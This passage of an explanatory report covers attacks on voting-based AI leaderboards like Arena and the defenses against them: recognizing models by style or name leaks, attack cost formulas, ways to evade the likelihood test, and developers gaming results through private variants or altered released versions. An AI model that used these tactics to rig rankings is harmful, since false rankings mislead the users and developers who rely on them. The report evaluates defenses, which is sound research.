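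A bettor also can't measure the model's strength well. Fifty battles would give a win rate accurate to within about 14 percentage points. Near an even score, that equals roughly 100 rating points, far more than the gap between the top models. Employees of the developer have a much larger advantage, because they know the codename, the planned release date and the results that Arena reports privately. An employee who bet on the ranking would be trading on inside information, and outsiders would struggle to tell such a bet from a lucky guess about a codename.

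More money is at stake in the stock market. Zhipu has been listed since January 2026, and its shares rose by nearly 40% around the time users identified Pony Alpha as its model. Old Zhang's AI Learning, in *GLM-5 Emerges First, Built on DeepSeek Tech, Triggering a 40% Stock Surge*, attributed the rise to the new model, although investors already expected GLM-5 that month and may have had other reasons to buy. After the Ox Alpha disclosure, users in Hugging Face's *Is this Ox Alpha?* thread linked to a South China Morning Post story about another jump in Zhipu's shares. Anyone who traced either model to Zhipu early could have bought shares before most investors heard. The same strategy would have failed a month after Pony Alpha, when the public suspected Zhipu of making Hunter Alpha, but the model was Xiaomi's.

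## Which blinding methods and vote protections hold up

A voting site can make its models harder to recognize, or it can limit what people can do once they recognize one. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly in simulations. No disguise hid the models well without changing the answers voters were supposed to judge. Logins, vote limits and checks for odd voting make an attack harder, but a patient attacker with many accounts could probably still get past them. Other designs rely less on secrecy, such as using known judges or scoring what a model achieved rather than which answer people preferred.

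### Filtering names and rewriting answers

Arena's filter for identity leaks discards votes cast after a model gives its name. An attacker can still identify a model this way, which is the easiest method, but the vote doesn't count. Nobody seems to have published how many leaks the filter catches. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* points out that a model can give its name in a form that a word filter doesn't recognize. A filter that dropped every conversation containing "Claude" would be too broad, because it would also discard honest votes on questions about Claude Monet.

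In January 2026, Arena began applying its vote filters more consistently and reported only minimal changes in the rankings. The leaks it had previously missed, or at least those the filters can detect, apparently had little effect on the rankings.

Removing a model's name from its answers doesn't hide its writing style. To hide the style, a site could have another AI model rewrite every answer before voters see it. Sun and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o mini rewrite answers in three ways, then training new classifiers on the rewritten answers.

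| What the classifier saw | Five commercial chatbots (guessing: 20%) | Four smaller open models (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 97.8% | 96.3% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% |

Because a paraphrase replaces much of the wording and a translation replaces all of it, the classifiers must have relied largely on content, such as which points a response includes and how much detail it gives. Only summarizing did much to hide which model wrote a response, and even then the classifier for the commercial chatbots was right nearly three times as often as guessing.

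The classifiers had an advantage in this test because they learned from thousands of answers that the same model had rewritten with the same instruction. A site might lower their accuracy by keeping its rewriting model secret and changing it often, but Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

Rewriting also spoils the comparison, because voters would be judging GPT-4o mini's prose and a model that explains things clearly would get little credit for it. A paraphrase could introduce mistakes into code or mathematics, and a summary leaves out most of the answer. Asking the models themselves to write short or plain answers is less intrusive, but when Sun and colleagues tried it, the classifier was still right more than 90% of the time.

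### Altering images slightly

Images are easier to disguise, because a program can alter many pixels slightly without changing what the picture shows. Naseh and colleagues designed a defense that makes an image look to an image encoder as if another model might have made it. The site sends the same prompt to all the other models and picks the image that differs most from the original. It then adjusts the original's pixels so that the encoder places the two images closer together. Because the site doesn't know which encoder an attacker uses, it chooses adjustments that work against several at once.

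A limit on how far any pixel value may move controls the visible damage.

| Largest change allowed | First guess correct | Right model among first three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 97% |
| 2 | 75% | 85% |
| 4 | 54% | 77% |
| 8 | 46% | 64% |

Even at the strongest setting, identification was about ten times more accurate than chance. The changes were more visible at that setting, and voters would have been judging altered pictures instead of the ones the models produced.

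Naseh and colleagues also tried to undo the mildest version, but both attempts made identification less accurate. Adding random noise lowered the attacker's accuracy from 75% to 69%, and running the image through another image model lowered it to 72%. They still warn that standard techniques can often reverse such changes, but their results don't support this. A stronger test would let the attacker alter the reference images in the same way before comparing them, but they don't report one.

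The defense could be expensive on a site where users write their own prompts. Getting one image from each commercial model costs about $1.08, so protecting a million battles would cost over $1 million. A site with a fixed list of prompts could generate the images once and reuse them.

### Why style control doesn't hide the models

Style control is a statistical correction for the effect of length and formatting on votes. People sometimes list it among Arena's protections, but it changes only the ratings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran Arena, explains the method. It adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

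log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + Σ (style coefficient × style difference)

The style differences cover length, headings, bold type and lists. For length, the difference is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so the same gap produces a larger value when the answers are short. A 20-token gap gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens.

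The method estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together from the same votes. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If the rescaling gives each difference a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer longer than its rival by one standard deviation has an advantage of about 43 rating points.

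The correction dropped GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that you can't tell from the votes alone whether length caused the wins. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it more accurate, so the correction could take away points that a model deserved.

Voters see the full answers, with their usual length and formatting, before any correction is applied to the scores, so someone who recognizes a model can still vote for it, and that vote still enters the calculation. Min and colleagues repeated their attack on a leaderboard corrected for length, and the target models still rose by about four places on average. One of them, Vicuna 7B, rose further than on the ordinary leaderboard in all four tests.

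Style control helps with a different problem, honest voters' preference for long answers. It needs separate estimates for different tasks. In August 2025, Arena made ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings the default on its search leaderboard again, after finding that style affected votes on search answers differently. Arena now uses the same statistical technique to correct for other biases, including a preference for the model on the left in battles that begin as ordinary chats.

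### The price of an attack

If a site can't hide its models, it can still make each adversarial vote expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for the total:

cost of attack = ⌈N / m⌉ × cost of an account + N × cost of an action + cost of the detector

N is the number of actions (interactions or votes) the attacker needs, and m is the number the site allows per account. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts.

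Without any protection, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the attacker pays only for the detector. Each prompt costs $2.20, which is $0.128 for each of ten commercial models plus $0.046 for each of 20 open ones. The researchers used 200 prompts, for a total of $440. An attacker who tried fewer prompts would pay less.

The paper then considers a site that rejects repeated prompts, or gives them less weight. An attacker whose detector works for only one prompt would need a new detector for every action. In the simulations, moving an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from second to first place took 45,000 interactions:

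45,000 × $2.20 = $99,000

That is 225 times the cost without protection, enough to deter fans and most bettors. But that cost applies only if nobody can build a detector that works on new prompts, and several researchers have built one.

Min and colleagues trained their classifier on about 100,000 answers, which would cost about $150 at these prices. Training took a few hours on two graphics processors. The classifier works on new prompts, so each one would add nothing to its cost, although its mistakes would waste some votes. Cho and Kim's InterPol detector also works on new prompts. For an attacker with a good general detector, unique prompts therefore add perhaps a few hundred dollars to the cost, rather than $99,000.

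The rule would also have to cover battles abandoned without a vote. The 45,000 interactions in the example led to only 696 votes. If the site checked for repetition only among prompts that came with a vote, the attacker would need at most 696 new detectors, which would cost about $1,530.

The cost falls further when the target appears often. For a newly added model that appears in one in five battles, the attack would take only about 3,500 interactions. Even with a new detector for each interaction, that comes to $7,700. A developer that can recognize its own model from a log or a watermark would not have to pay for detectors.

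Rejecting repeated prompts also discards honest votes, because Cohere's records showed that people often submit the same prompts. Giving repeated prompts less weight would still count those honest votes in part, but it would also give the attacker's repeated prompts some influence.

### Logins, limits and CAPTCHAs

The formula shows why a site needs both a login and a vote limit. Without a vote limit, an attacker has to buy only one account, and without a login, new accounts are free. The table shows what the accounts for 45,000 interactions would cost at two hypothetical prices.

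| Interactions allowed per account | Accounts needed | At $0.50 per account | At $5 per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1 | $0.50 | $5 |
| 100 | 450 | $225 | $2,250 |
| 10 | 4,500 | $2,250 | $22,500 |

Logging in takes little effort for most honest users because they already have an email address, a social media profile or a phone number, but an attacker has to obtain many of these. The type of login matters because phone numbers are usually harder to get in bulk than email addresses.

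These totals apply only if the limit is permanent, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* recommends limits per period of time. With a limit of ten interactions a day, 450 accounts could complete the attack in ten days. A daily limit therefore protects best against attackers with little time, such as someone whose bet settles the next day.

The paper suggests setting the limit from honest users' past behavior, for instance at the median. A median limit would be strict, because up to half of honest users would reach it, including the enthusiasts who supply many of the votes. Arena tells visitors they may submit as many prompts and votes as they like, although it had some rate limiting by early 2025.

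Requiring a login can also change the results, even when nobody is attacking the ranking. People who have to identify themselves may ask different questions, particularly about health, sex or politics, and the ranking would then reflect a narrower range of use.

CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs, raise the cost of each action. If a solving service charged a fifth of a cent per puzzle, 45,000 puzzles would cost $90. Naseh and colleagues note that automated tools can also get past CAPTCHAs. The puzzles still stop simple scripts, but requiring one before every vote would annoy honest users much more than it would hinder a determined attacker.

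None of these measures stops an attacker who hires real people to vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes blocking an attacker with enough money as close to impossible, and measures defenses by how much they raise the cost of an attack.

### Spotting abnormal voters

Honest users mostly agree about which models are better, so a site can look for people whose votes don't fit. The same paper proposes a likelihood test. For each vote, the site estimates the probability p that an honest user would have voted that way. It then combines the votes:

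T = −2 × ln(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

Unlikely votes make a user's T large. The site simulates many honest users with the same number of votes and flags the user if fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as high.

Suppose honest voters choose the stronger model 70% of the time in every battle, while a random voter chooses it about half the time. If the random voter has chosen the stronger model in 10 of 20 votes, the test gives 4.8%, which is too high for the site to flag them. At 25 of 50 votes, the test gives 0.2%, and the site flags them.

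Most accounts never cast that many votes. The 1.67 million votes in the paper's data came from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 each. The test reveals very little about someone who has voted three or four times.

It also flags some honest people. With a 1% threshold, about 4,800 of those users would fail by chance alone, and people with unusual needs would fail more often. For example, someone who writes only in Persian might reasonably prefer a model that most English speakers dislike.

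In the paper's experiments, the test caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but those who followed the public ranking in those battles easily avoided detection. The target appears so rarely that an account with 50 votes would contain, on average, less than one adversarial vote. The rest would look normal, so T would barely change.

#### Publishing slightly wrong ratings

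To catch people who copy the ranking, the site could publish one with random errors. It would keep the true ratings and compare two probabilities for each user:

likelihood ratio = probability of these votes under the published ratings / probability under the true ratings

A high ratio suggests the person is following the published table rather than judging the answers. In the experiments, adding more noise improved detection but also moved the published ranking further from the true one.

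That is a bad tradeoff when the top models are so close. Suppose the site adds noise with a standard deviation of ten points to each rating. Readers would then see two models seven points apart, like first and second place in November 2026, in the wrong order 31% of the time. The typical error in the gap between them would be 14 points, which changes the predicted win rate by only two percentage points, so a site would learn almost nothing from a few votes between these models.

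The true votes would also have to stay secret, because anyone who had them could calculate the real ratings. This conflicts with letting outsiders check the leaderboard. In an earlier policy, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025 onward. In its 2026 policy, Arena promises to share only portions of its data, but the company has published its rating software and still invites audits.

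Releasing every vote is risky because attackers in the most realistic simulation gained more places when they had the full records. But the same records would help auditors find manipulation.

### Three defenses tested against stronger attacks

Min and colleagues tested whether defenses could stop attackers who vote in every battle, as well as those who wait for one model.

Suspending repetitive voters worked best, but against only one kind of attacker. If a user made the same choice many times in a row, such as abstaining or choosing a tie, the site discarded that user's next 200 votes. This removed about 80% of the places gained by an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent, even when the site waited for 100 repetitions, which should spare most honest users. The rule doesn't work against attackers who vary their votes, as they do in all the stronger strategies.

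The likelihood test detected random voters and the version of the attack that uses full vote records. But when the researchers made about a fifth of that attacker's votes normal, detection fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The version that uses only public ratings was hard to detect even without this change, which is worrying because it also needs less information.

The third defense filters votes instead of users, so spreading votes over many accounts doesn't help the attacker. The site uses past ratings to predict each result and discards a vote if the losing model's predicted chance of winning was above a set threshold. The table shows how many places the target still gained.

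| Attack | Discard if the loser's predicted chance was over 90% | Over 80% | Over 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote only for the target, otherwise abstain | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Vote in every battle, using full vote records | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Vote in every battle, using public ratings | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Without the filter, the two attacks that use every battle gained about ten places. Even the strictest setting left them with six or seven.

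The filter would not discard any vote between two of the top fifteen models. A 70% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 147 points, and in November 2026 only 34 points separated the first model from the fifteenth. The filter could catch votes for very weak models over the leaders, and Huang, Shen and colleagues found that votes like these could decide first place.

The filter would also distort honest results. Suppose one model beats another 75% of the time. At the strictest setting, the site would discard all the weaker model's wins, so the stronger one would appear to win every time. The filter therefore exaggerates large gaps and makes it harder for an underrated model to recover.

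### Known judges and assigned prompts

A site can recruit its own judges instead of relying on anonymous voters. Judges who are under contract and known by name can't easily open many accounts, and the organizer can check their qualifications. MT-Bench was the hardest ranking to overturn when Huang, Shen and colleagues removed votes, and its use of expert judges may be part of the reason.

Panels give more control over who the judges are but show less about how models do in ordinary use. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes this tension and cites earlier research in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated generated text very differently from schoolteachers. A careful panel can therefore give a reliable answer that doesn't apply to other people. Panel judges can also recognize models, so a panel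 still needs to hide the names.

Panels are also too expensive to distinguish the top models. Based on Singh and colleagues' formula for rating error, it takes about 19,000 battles per model to distinguish two models rated seven points apart with 95% confidence, which is $19,000 each at one dollar per judgment. An organizer with less money could still find large differences and report smaller ones as ties.

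A site could check a large public vote against a small verified panel. Suri and colleagues suggest comparing two leaderboards, because a growing difference between them can be a sign of manipulation. If a model rose 30 points with the public and not at all with the panel, the operator would have reason to examine that model's public votes.

Assigning prompts also prevents people from asking a model its name, testing its knowledge cutoff or entering a secret trigger. It helps with strategic prompting too, in which a person chooses prompts that suit a favored model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested this attack on Arena data, along with strategic voting and strategic nomination, in which a developer chooses which models to enter. It found the rankings vulnerable to all three. Better disguises wouldn't prevent strategic prompting or nomination, because those choices are made before any answer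 appears. The paper also discusses changes to the voting page and to the way a site combines votes. Its main results assume that attackers can identify the models.

But assigned prompts don't prevent identification from style, as Naseh and colleagues showed with prompts from Artificial Analysis's image leaderboard. A fixed list is the worst case, since attackers can prepare for all the prompts and developers can train on them. If the site chose only prompts that produce similar outputs across models, voters would have little to compare. New prompts for each battle are better, but someone has to write them, and they will be less varied than questions from millions of users.

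### Delaying the names and the rankings

Arena shows the models' names right after each vote, which gives an attacker a labeled example of each model's answers. This matters mainly for codenamed models, which outsiders usually can't query anywhere else, because anyone can collect labeled answers from public models through an API. Showing the codename a week later, or never, would make it harder for an attacker to learn such a model's style and then vote for it.

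Nobody appears to have tested how much a delay would help. It would probably reduce the number of votes, since part of the fun for visitors is finding out which model they preferred. A delay would also have hidden the codenames that Singh and colleagues used to expose private testing.

Sites can also delay changes to the ranking. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) suggests postponing updates, reporting results more cautiously or collecting more votes on particular comparisons when a few votes could change the order. If a model takes the lead by seven points, for example, a site could wait for 5,000 more battles between the top two before announcing the change. The delay gives the operator time to find suspicious votes and makes a short burst of adversarial votes less useful to a bettor. The paper acknowledges that attackers can use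 the same calculations to find where a few votes would change the ranking.

### Rules for developers

Protections against false votes don't affect best-of-N submission, because the votes behind it can all be honest. According to The Decoder, Singh and colleagues instead proposed keeping every tested variant visible, limiting how many versions a company could submit at a time, giving all models fairer exposure, and recording which models the site had removed and why.

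Capping the number of variants reduces the part of the score that comes from luck. For identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the average bonus from luck would fall from about 14 points with 50 variants to about 10 with a cap of ten and about 5 with a cap of three. Even two variants would give a bonus of 3.6 points, half the gap between first and second place.

Scoring the released model only on new votes would remove the bonus completely, without a cap. Arena can do this, and in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward. It gave no reason in the change log. Arena's policy doesn't require this for codenamed models.

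If all the variants' scores were published, readers could see how many attempts a company had made. Competitors could also see what the company was working on, and some developers might move their tests to private panels. Arena's current rules don't require publishing all the scores or set a fixed cap.

Arena has done more to make sure that the model it ranks is the one people can use. It asks developers for written confirmation that the two are identical and requires them to keep the model available for at least 30 days. In April 2026, its rules still allowed developers to choose a system prompt for a public model on the site, which could make the model behave differently from the version customers got. The current rules omit that permission but don't forbid the practice.

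Detectors could help enforce the matching rule. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, whose research Sun and colleagues mention, developed a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same model. Arena could save answers from the tested version and use the test to compare them with answers from the released one. This would probably catch a swap as large as Maverick's. A small adjustment would be harder to detect, and a match would not prove that the models were identical.

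### Scoring what happened

A voter's preference matters less when the score depends on whether the work succeeded. A program passes or fails its tests even if everyone knows which model wrote it. Arena partly applies this idea in Agent Arena, which uses signals from users' sessions.

These signals can be wrong even when nobody is gaming them. Until September 2026, Agent Arena's "steerability" score measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user pointed it out. Models that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to earn credit, and getting things right the first time earned none. The newest models needed fewer corrections, a strength the score didn't measure. Arena now scores every turn that it can judge.

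The score for recovering from failed commands had a similar fault. Its simple rules sometimes counted a correct test or an empty search as an error, and treated any later success as a recovery. In October, Arena replaced the rules with an AI judge that examines what each command was for, and many models changed position. An AI judge may favor models from its own family, so the change brings back one of the problems that outcome scoring was supposed to avoid. The risk is probably smaller when the judge is checking whether a command worked than when it is choosing between essays.

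Outcome scores also cover only tasks whose results someone can check, so open-ended requests still need votes.

### What operators use in 2026

Arena combines several of these protections. Before 2025, it had Cloudflare's bot detection, rate limits and a check for malicious users. In early 2025 it was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. Suri and colleagues report that Arena also monitored prompts for signs of coordinated voting. Arena's change log lists the later additions.

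| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Removes votes from users with statistically abnormal patterns |
| September 2025 | Marks scores from anonymous testing as preliminary |
| January 2026 | Applies identity and quality filters more consistently, and removes duplicate votes on images and video |
| March 2026 | Lets only the person who wrote a video prompt vote on the results |
| May 2026 | Corrects for the advantage of models related to the one used earlier in a chat |
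| June 2026 | Opens Agent Arena, which scores behavior during a task |

Arena described its filter for abnormal voters as a way to remove arbitrary votes. Arena hasn't published how many votes the filter removes, how many honest users it affects, or how well it works against someone who copies the ranking. The simulations suggest that the filter should catch careless voters more easily than skilled attackers.

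Unreleased models give Arena some accidental protection. Its rules reserve at least 20% of battles for public models, so up to 80% can include a codenamed one. Attackers normally can't collect a codenamed model's answers in advance, and a detector may mistake it for another model. But the protection is limited, because Min and colleagues' attack still worked with some unfamiliar models in the pool.

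Other sites use different safeguards. Artificial Analysis assigns the prompts for its image comparisons, and LLM Stats scores new models cautiously, which reduces the effect of a short run of false votes. Suri and colleagues found that leaderboards vary in how much they verify their users, so results for Arena may not apply to a site with fewer votes and weaker checks.

The table compares the protections by the threat they address. "Untested" means the evidence comes from reasoning rather than an experiment on the protection itself.

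| Protection | Threat addressed | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding votes after a name leak | Asking a model who it is | Small effect on rankings when Arena applied it more consistently; useless against style | Some honest votes lost |
| Rewriting text | Recognition by style | Weak: 91–92% accuracy after paraphrase or translation, 58% after summary | Voters judge altered answers |
| Altering images | Recognition by style | Moderate: accuracy falls from 90% to 46–75% | Visible damage, many extra images |
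| Style control | Honest preference for length and formatting | Changes ranks, but attacks still gain about four places | May penalize useful detail |
| Login with vote limits | Many votes from one person | Raises costs in the formula; depends on the price of accounts | Fewer votes, possibly different questions |
| CAPTCHAs | Simple scripts | Weak against paid solvers and automated tools | Annoyance |
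| Unique prompts | Detectors built for one prompt | Up to $99,000 in theory, far less against general detectors | Common questions lost |
| Likelihood test | Random or careless voters | Good after many votes, weak against people who copy the ranking | Some honest users flagged |
| Noisy published ratings | People who copy the ranking | Works better as noise grows | Readers see wrong ranks |
| Suspending repetitive voters | Attackers who wait for one model | Removed 80% of the gain | Little, but easy to avoid |
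| Discarding surprising votes | Votes spread over many accounts | Weak: stronger attacks still gained six or seven places | Exaggerates large gaps |
| Vetted panel | Fake accounts | MT-Bench was hard to overturn, but no direct test | Expensive, less like ordinary use |
| Assigned prompts | Revealing questions, triggers, favorable prompts | Doesn't stop recognition: 91% for images | Less variety |
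| Delayed names | Learning to recognize codenamed models | Untested | Less fun, harder audits |
| Delayed rankings | Short bursts of adversarial votes | Untested | Slower news |
| Caps on variants | Lucky scores from private testing | Calculated bonus falls from 14 points to 5 with a cap of three | Less feedback for developers |
| Publishing every variant | Hidden private testing | Untested | Reveals unreleased work |
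| Matching tested and released models | Ranking a special version | Depends on honesty or later checks | Little |
| Scoring outcomes | Brand loyalty and adversarial votes | Plausible, but Arena had to correct two of its measures | Covers only some tasks |
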